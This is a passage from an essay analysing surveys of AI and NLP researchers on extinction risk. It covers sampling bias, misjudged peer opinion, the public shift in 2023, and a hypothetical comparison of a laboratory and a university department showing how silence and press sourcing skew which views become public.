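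The choice of statements adds to the problem. According to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by one of the organisers, early testers of the questionnaire pushed for wording that seemed controversial or debatable. Respondents could reasonably expect an even split on many such statements. Also according to the summary, people read the catastrophe statement in very different ways, and some thought of an unreliable system launching weapons by mistake. Others objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with something milder.

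The biggest doubt is about the sample. The organisers advertised the survey openly, 37% of respondents heard about it on Twitter, and the 327 respondents were only about 5% of the people who qualified. Respondents were guessing the opinion of the whole field, but the organisers could check the guesses only against the views of people who replied. If concerned researchers were 1.5 times as likely to take part, their true share of the field was about 27%, and the guess of 37% was ten points too high. In that case concerned researchers were the louder group, and respondents may have overestimated their share because they formed their impressions on Twitter, where many of them found the survey.

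The survey shows that a field can overestimate how many of its members hold a prominent view. Only 17% of respondents believed in scaling as a complete solution, yet they expected nearly half to believe in it. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of large models may not reflect what most NLP researchers think. Respondents also underestimated, by 19 points, how many of their peers consider much NLP research dubious. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be less likely to speak publicly, or that people may hear the critics and assume they are unrepresentative. Respondents underestimated how many of their peers expected the field to do good, too, and Michael and colleagues think pessimists may be overrepresented in public debate. Guessing towards the middle would also produce this underestimate.

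People outside the field were further off in their estimates, possibly even those who work on AI safety. One commenter on the summary, on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or consider it potentially catastrophic.

ESPAI asked a narrower question about colleagues. In 2023, 44% of those asked thought they differed little from the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. They may be right, since many people must be near the middle of any range of opinions. But researchers who expect similar dates may not share the same fears, and the question did not ask for a numerical estimate of the field's opinion.

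### Before and after 2023

Until 2023, few eminent researchers warned publicly about extinction, and a researcher who did had a good chance of sounding foolish. In the 2022 ESPAI, 59% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, so a concerned researcher had reason to expect that colleagues would dismiss her.

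Publicly voiced concern jumped between the 2022 and 2023 survey waves, with the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. But opinions in the survey hardly moved, and the average answer to the general extinction question rose by only half a point. Support for giving AI safety research more priority had grown from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, then rose only two more points by 2023. The earlier increase is too large to be chance, even though only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022. Private opinion seems to have shifted mostly before public statements did.

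This timing suggests that some researchers hid their concerns before 2023 and that some of them spoke up that year. In Kuran's terms, Hinton was the person who would go first, and he had enough standing to make many others willing to follow at once. Among ordinary researchers, however, the change was smaller than it looked. The share who blamed concerns on misunderstanding fell only from 59% to 55%, which could be chance. The biggest change was that prominent scientists and the heads of leading companies had publicly endorsed the concern.

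A researcher who starts voicing concern may have changed their mind rather than stopped being afraid to speak. Matuschak reports in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* that Bengio wrote in April 2023 that he would probably not have signed the pause letter a year earlier, because AI had since sped up unexpectedly and his opinion had changed. He was not hiding that opinion in 2022. Survey results for the whole field can stay flat while a few famous people change their minds, and those few get most of the coverage.

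How much someone risks by speaking also depends on what they ask for. Several heads of AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, but no head of a leading US company signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. It had become respectable to agree that extinction deserves attention, but not to oppose the product one's employer is trying to build. This fits the story of the employee who was afraid to sign.

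Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed the panic over Coxon's post to millions of people discovering that leading researchers routinely debate and calculate the risk of extinction. On this account, concerned researchers had already been discussing the risk, but in papers, forums and offices that most people never see.

### A worried laboratory and an unworried department

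Fear of standing out depends on what colleagues think, so the concerned can be quiet in one workplace and the unconcerned in another. A sceptic of AI risk stands out at Anthropic, where the chief executive is worried about it, while a worried doctoral student stands out in a university department where most professors share LeCun's scepticism.

Whole sectors differ much less. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median risk in ESPAI, and Karanam found that about 3% of each group in the UCL survey named existential risk. But a few laboratories with unusual opinions would barely affect the industry figures.

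Two hypothetical workplaces illustrate how the silence of people who are outnumbered at work affects which views become public. A laboratory has 80 concerned researchers and 20 unconcerned ones, while a department has 20 concerned and 80 unconcerned. Members of each workplace's majority speak publicly 10% of the time, and members of its minority 5%.

| | Laboratory | Department | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
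| Concerned researchers who speak | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Unconcerned researchers who speak | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Concerned share of speakers | 89% | 11% | 50% |
| True share | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Each workplace looks more uniform than it is, but the two errors cancel out and the overall picture is accurate. Then reporters decide that people who build the most advanced models make better sources, and quote laboratory staff five times as often. The public hears 41 concerned voices for every 13 unconcerned ones, so the concerned share is 76%. If everyone had spoken 10% of the time, it would have been 70%. Silence therefore adds only six points, and reporters' preference for laboratory staff adds the other twenty.

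The example is symmetrical, but in the real field university departments employ far more researchers than the frontier laboratories. A heavy focus on laboratories is therefore more misleading, because it magnifies a smaller group. Among researchers who keep quiet, a worried student in an ordinary department is also more typical than a sceptic at Anthropic, even if both feel equally uncomfortable.

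Organisers could find out who stays quiet in each workplace by asking staff there the NLP survey's paired questions. Staff would estimate the risk themselves, guess what share of their colleagues gave at least 10%, and say whether they had ever voiced their opinion at work or in public. If sceptics at a laboratory guessed that 95% of their colleagues were concerned when the real figure was 70%, they would be underestimating how many colleagues shared their scepticism. In a department where many staff were worried, the survey might instead find that people underestimated how many colleagues were concerned.
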